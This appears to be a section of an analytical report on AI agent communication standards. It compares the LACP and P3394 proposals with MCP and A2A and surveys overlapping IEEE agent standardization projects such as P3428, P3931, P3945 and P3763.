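Li and colleagues measured LACP's overhead by sending 10,000 requests each to a LACP server and to an ordinary server without signatures. A 51-byte message grew by 500%, to 306 bytes, while a 151-byte message grew by about 190% and a 1,964-byte message by 30%. Each request took about 0.03 milliseconds longer, or roughly 3%. In a separate test, they changed the amount in a signed payment from 100 to 10,000, and the server rejected it. The server also rejected the second copy of a valid message, a check that would keep a traveller from buying the same ticket twice.

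These results support signing messages and numbering transactions, but they are much weaker support for a new universal standard. Li and colleagues ran everything on one machine and compared LACP with an unsecured server, not with MCP or A2A. The signatures use an existing web standard that other protocols can also adopt, and version 1.0 of A2A already has signed agent cards. In the one test of interoperability, an agent used a calculator on a LACP server, but Li and colleagues had to write a custom tool on the agent's side to produce the messages. They did not test whether several steps succeed or fail together, which matters to a traveller who wants both the flight and the hotel, or neither.

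The history Li and colleagues cite can also be used to argue against relying on a formal standard. The international standards bodies backed OSI, a rival set of protocols that lost to TCP/IP, whose developers had working networks early on. The variety of protocols that worried Li and colleagues has since shrunk without a formal standard, as IBM's protocol and A2A, which they list separately, have merged.

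Marro and Torr argue that LLM agents can translate between data formats and use websites built for people, so two services no longer need to adopt the same interface to connect. An agent can read two airlines' documentation, work out which fields correspond and write the connecting code, which developers can then reuse. If an airline has no API, the agent can fill in the booking form. They cite as evidence WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

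Models have improved since January, so the remaining failures on WebArena are a weak objection. Marro and Torr themselves raise a more serious one, that an agent can invent a match between two fields or leave one out, and corrupt the data without anyone noticing. Suppose one airline records departures in local time and another in universal time. A flight that leaves Chicago at 9 p.m. on Tuesday then has Wednesday's date in the second system. An agent that misses this books the wrong day, and both systems report success. Developers can catch such a mistake if they test the connecting code once and then reuse it, but an agent that translates the data afresh each time may make a new one.

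Better translation does not help with permission. However well an agent understands the airline's booking form, the airline still can't tell whether the traveller agreed to pay, or who bears the loss if the agent was wrong. Marro and Torr accept this and want signed documents that set out what each agent may do. They also call for open protocols that standards bodies help to maintain, with adapters between MCP, A2A and later protocols.

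The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both call for strict, verifiable rules on who sent a message and what the sender may do. They differ on how far agents also need a shared vocabulary for the request itself. Experience with MCP supports Marro and Torr on this point, since airlines can already name their tools as they like and leave the model to interpret the names. On that reading, the case for a formal standard is stronger for the authentication item in P3394's scope than for the items on prompts or API syntax.

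## The committee's other generative AI and agent projects, 2023 to 2026

P3394 is one of more than seventy open projects in the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, and several of the newer ones also concern agents. The committee's own list, IEEE Computer Society's *Active PARs*, puts P3394 at "SA Ballot: Invitation", which means IEEE was inviting people to join the group that will vote on the standard. The working group presumably had a draft that the committee considered ready, or nearly ready, for a vote, though no draft is public. More than fifty of the other projects were still at "Draft Development". The list probably dates from shortly before 22 September 2026, because several projects on it were still waiting for a review meeting on that date.

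### The committee

Richard Tong chairs the committee and leads the P3394 working group. Jeanine DeFalco of the University of New Haven is vice-chair, Randy Soper is secretary, and Christy Bahn is IEEE's program manager. The committee is responsible for standards for the "governance and practice" of AI where this involves machine learning, algorithms and the data they use.

The IEEE Computer Society lists about eighty members of the committee. Many work at universities, and others at companies such as Alibaba, Huawei, Lenovo, China Mobile and Nvidia. Nobody gives Anthropic, Google or OpenAI as an affiliation. Those companies could still take part in a working group or a ballot, since the committee only oversees the drafting. But P3394 would not matter much unless the developers of MCP and A2A adopted it, and they seem to have no seat on the committee.

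The committee's web page lists four needs: common ground on AI governance across jurisdictions, interoperability, frameworks for subjects such as AI agents and model evaluation, and shared terminology, data formats and interfaces. It also groups some projects under four labels. P3396 on AI risk is under policy, P3419 on testing language models is under evaluation, and P3123 on terminology is under semantics. P3394 is under architecture, along with a project on training and running large models across many machines and another on building applications with them.

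The selection is out of date. It still includes P2863, on how organizations govern AI, which the board approved as a standard in mid-2026, according to IEEE SA (2026). It also omits all the agent projects that the board authorized after P3394.

### Models and industries, 2023 and 2024

The board authorized P3419, IEEE SA's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*, on the same day as P3394. Its scope organizes tests by capability, task and metric. For a travel assistant, the capability might be keeping to a user's limits, the task might be choosing a flight under $250, and the metric might be the share of correct choices. P3419 overlaps little with P3394 because it covers how well a model performs, not how it communicates.

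P3396 dates from the same day, and DeFalco chairs its working group. It is a recommended practice, so it gives advice rather than requirements, and it covers how to define and evaluate AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025) explains the thinking behind it and separates process risks, which come from how people build or run a system, from outcome risks, which come from what the system produces. An airline's careless testing of its booking agent is a process risk. The chance that the agent sells a ticket for the wrong day is an outcome risk, which careful testing reduces but does not eliminate. A third project from that day, P3395, concerns safeguards against dangers such as malicious use and "rogue" AI, and neither its scope nor P3396's includes a message format.

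The first real overlap with P3394 came eleven weeks later, on 6 December 2023, when the board authorized P3428, the *Standard for Large Language Model Agents for AI-powered Education*. Its scope has five parts: the components of an educational agent, "agent interoperability protocols", an agent's life cycle from deployment to retirement, ways to adapt a general model to education, and evaluation. The interoperability part includes a communication protocol between LLM agents and other components of educational systems. This is very close to what is planned in P3394 for agents in general, and P3428's scope excludes nothing.

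The committee then turned to particular industries. P3447, *System Architecture and General Requirements for Pre-trained Large Language Models (LLM) Applications*, dates from February 2024 and covers smart homes, including platforms, model capabilities and safety. P3481, *Standard for the Functional Requirements for Cybersecurity-Specific Large Language Models*, followed in September. It describes a model that helps security staff analyse data, including the model's security goals, threat-handling procedures and deployment requirements. Neither scope includes communication between agents.

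P3507, IEEE SA's *Standard for Multimodal Large Language Models Platform for Automotive Services*, comes closer to P3394. The board authorized it in December 2024 for in-car models that handle images or sound as well as text. Its scope includes procedures for building and testing these models, interfaces between applications and the car's platform, and API inputs and outputs for "an ecosystem of service agents". If a driver asked the car to book a flight, P3507 could govern the request from the driver's travel application to the car's platform, while P3394 governed the request from the car to the airline. The car's developers would have to translate between the two standards if they named the departure date differently.

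### Agent projects, 2025 and 2026

The board authorized P3709, IEEE SA's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 10 September 2025. Its two-sentence scope describes a technical framework for agentic AI that "addresses commercial utilization" and sets specific requirements. The scope doesn't name any of those requirements, so the framework could include a complete agent interface or none at all.

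IEEE SA's P3777, *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, followed three months later. It covers metrics, test procedures and the reporting of results. Its preferred measures have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. It may include measures of interoperability, but "without prescribing agent-to-agent interoperation". A tester could therefore report that an agent completes bookings through P3394, A2A or both, but P3777 would not require either.

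P3931, IEEE SA's *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability*, has the most detailed scope of the group. The board authorized it on 26 March 2026. It covers how one agent finds another, which P3394's scope does not mention. An A2A agent card describes an airline's agent to an assistant that already has the airline's address. P3931 adds registries that an assistant can search without knowing any airline in advance.

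In the flight example, each airline would register a machine-readable description of what its agent can do, what inputs it takes, which versions it supports and where to reach it. The traveller's assistant would ask a registry for agents that sell seats from Chicago to New York. The assistant would then filter out incompatible versions, rank the rest by criteria such as response time, and contact the best one. If two registries held different descriptions of the same agent, P3931's rules for synchronizing registries would have to determine which was correct.

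A description can also be false. The project's statement of purpose, reproduced in Galpin (2026), *IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter, issue #2*, treats this as a problem specific to automated dealings. A person may notice that a booking site looks suspicious, but an assistant that relies only on the description has much less evidence to judge by. P3931 therefore calls for digital signatures and for ways to detect misleading descriptions. Both are necessary because a signature proves who published a description and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest seller can sign a false one.

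The scope of P3931 excludes identity frameworks, trust scores, rules for governing collaboration, and the business vocabulary of particular fields. P3931 could therefore help an assistant find an agent that sells flights, but it would not define "flight" or "fare", and establishing who runs the agent would require another standard.

On the same day the board authorized P3971, IEEE SA's *Standard for Interoperability Specification for Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems*. It applies to research agents and to "intelligent wet-lab equipment", meaning laboratory machines that handle liquids and samples. An agent that plans an experiment might send instructions to a pipetting robot from another manufacturer. The standard is meant to provide a standard description of interoperability and the basic components for carrying out such work, but its scope names no protocol and lists no exclusions. A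 related project from February 2026, P3933, sets out what agents for materials research should be able to do, including working with outside tools and data.

### Agent projects in other IEEE committees

The Computer Society's Smart Manufacturing Standards Committee has its own agent projects. On 12 February 2026, the board authorized P3945 on the architecture of industrial agent systems, P3945.1 on communication between agents, and P3945.2 on agents' access to tools and data (IEEE SA, 2026). The split between P3945.1 and P3945.2 resembles the one between A2A and MCP.

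IEEE SA's *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents* gives the scopes of all three. P3945.2 covers the connection between an agent and outside resources, tools and control systems, and requires it to be secure and auditable. A factory agent may need to read a temperature sensor and may also be able to stop a conveyor belt. An interface that separates these two kinds of access can allow the reading freely, restrict the stop command and record both. The project describes its result as a "reference interface model" that is "implementation-neutral", so it may define the kinds of interface and leave the exact messages to a protocol such as MCP.

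P3945.1 overlaps more directly with P3394. It sets baseline requirements for messages between agents from different vendors and covers how agents advertise their capabilities and find one another, which P3931 took up six weeks later. The scope calls the standard a "profile", which in standards work usually means a selection of options from an existing protocol, but the scope does not name the protocol.

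P3931 leaves out identity, but another Computer Society committee has a project on it. P3763, the *Standard for a Framework for Trusted Digital Identity-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks*, dates from September 2025 and covers how agents obtain and manage credentials. It also includes plans for a "Know Your Agent" service, similar to the identity checks that banks carry out on customers. An airline could use such credentials to check which company runs an assistant and whether its actions are authorized. P3763 partly overlaps with P3394's item on authentication and authorization.

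More agent projects may follow. IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) lists a request from the Communications Society for a recommended practice on governing autonomous agents, and one from the Computer Society's blockchain committee for a reference architecture for an "Internet of Agents". The agenda does not show whether the board approved either project.

### Division of labour or duplication

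None of these scopes cites P3394 or appears in its scope, so the overlaps in the table are inferred from the scopes' wording. Scopes can refer to other standards. For example, P3945's scope mentions IEC 62264, an international standard for factory systems, and the scope of the committee's own project on autonomous driving refers to SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. The drafts may contain references that the scopes lack.

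| Project | Where it meets P3394's scope | Limits in its own scope |
|---|---|---|
| P3428, education | A protocol between LLM agents | Education only |
| P3507, cars | API inputs and outputs | Automotive platforms only |
| P3709, agentic AI | Unclear | None given |
| P3777, benchmarks | May measure interoperability | Does not prescribe it |
| P3931, discovery | Addresses and versions of agents | No identity, trust scores or business vocabulary |
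| P3971, science | Communication between agents | Scientific systems only |
| P3945.1, factories | Messages between agents | Industrial agents only |
| P3945.2, factories | Secure access to tools | Industrial agents; no fixed implementation |
| P3763, identity | Authentication and authorization | None given |

The projects can be read as a division of labour. An assistant would find the airline's agent through P3931, check who runs it through P3763 and book through P3394, and a tester would measure the result with P3777. The scopes of P3931 and P3777 support this reading, because both exclude work that other standards could do. P3931's stated purpose also describes it as a "foundational interoperability layer" for "higher-level agent frameworks", which implies that others will write those frameworks. On this reading, P3428 and P3971 would be P3394 with additions for schools and laboratories.

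However, the scope of P3428 does not state this. Suppose a school's tutoring agent, built to P3428, has to book flights for a class trip. If P3428 adopts P3394's messages and adds fields for courses and pupils, the agent can deal with the airline directly. If P3428 defines its own messages, the agent's developers must implement both standards or write a translator, which a common interface was supposed to make unnecessary. Factory agents built to P3945.1 could have the same problem when they order parts from a supplier outside manufacturing.

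There is some evidence that IEEE's groups do not always know about each other's work. Darren Galpin, the Computer Society's vice-president for standards activities in 2026, started *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter* that February to address this. In it, Galpin (2026) admits that he worked in standards for many years without knowing that the society's different committees existed or what they were writing. His account makes accidental duplication between P3394 and the manufacturing projects quite plausible. It is much weaker evidence of accidental duplication with P3428, because P3428 belongs to P3394's own committee and Tong and colleagues discussed the two projects side by side in 2024.

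IEEE SA's *Generative AI and Foundation Model Subcommittee* describes the committee's group responsible for coordinating standards on large models. The committee may delegate decisions on new projects and ballots to this group. Its chair and secretary come from Shanghai AI Lab and its vice-chair from Intel. Its listed topics range from foundation models and training data to models for finance, medicine and education. The list does not include agents, but it is not meant to be complete.

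The projects also differ in who may vote. P3394, P3428 and P3709 are individual projects, in which people take part in their own right. P3777, P3931 and P3971 are entity projects, in which companies and other organizations vote. Someone who has worked on P3394 independently can't simply join P3931 as a voting member and bring the P3394 design along, so the two groups probably need a more formal link than a few shared volunteers.

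The scopes of P3931 and P3777 look deliberately complementary to P3394, while P3428 and P3945.1 look like duplicates unless their drafts adopt its messages. There is still time for that, since IEEE SA's list of the committee's published standards to 2026 includes none of the projects discussed here from P3419 to P3971, and the committee's own list shows them all at the drafting stage. P3945.2 also remains an active project. The closest published standards cover related subjects, such as IEEE 3559-2026 on multimodal models in smart homes, which the board approved in February 2026 while the older P3447 was still being drafted. Of the committee's projects meant to define a protocol between LLM agents, only P3394 has reached the ballot stage. The groups behind P3428 and P3971 could therefore cite its text instead of writing their own, and their members can join the P3394 ballot and object to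 anything that would not work in a classroom or a laboratory.
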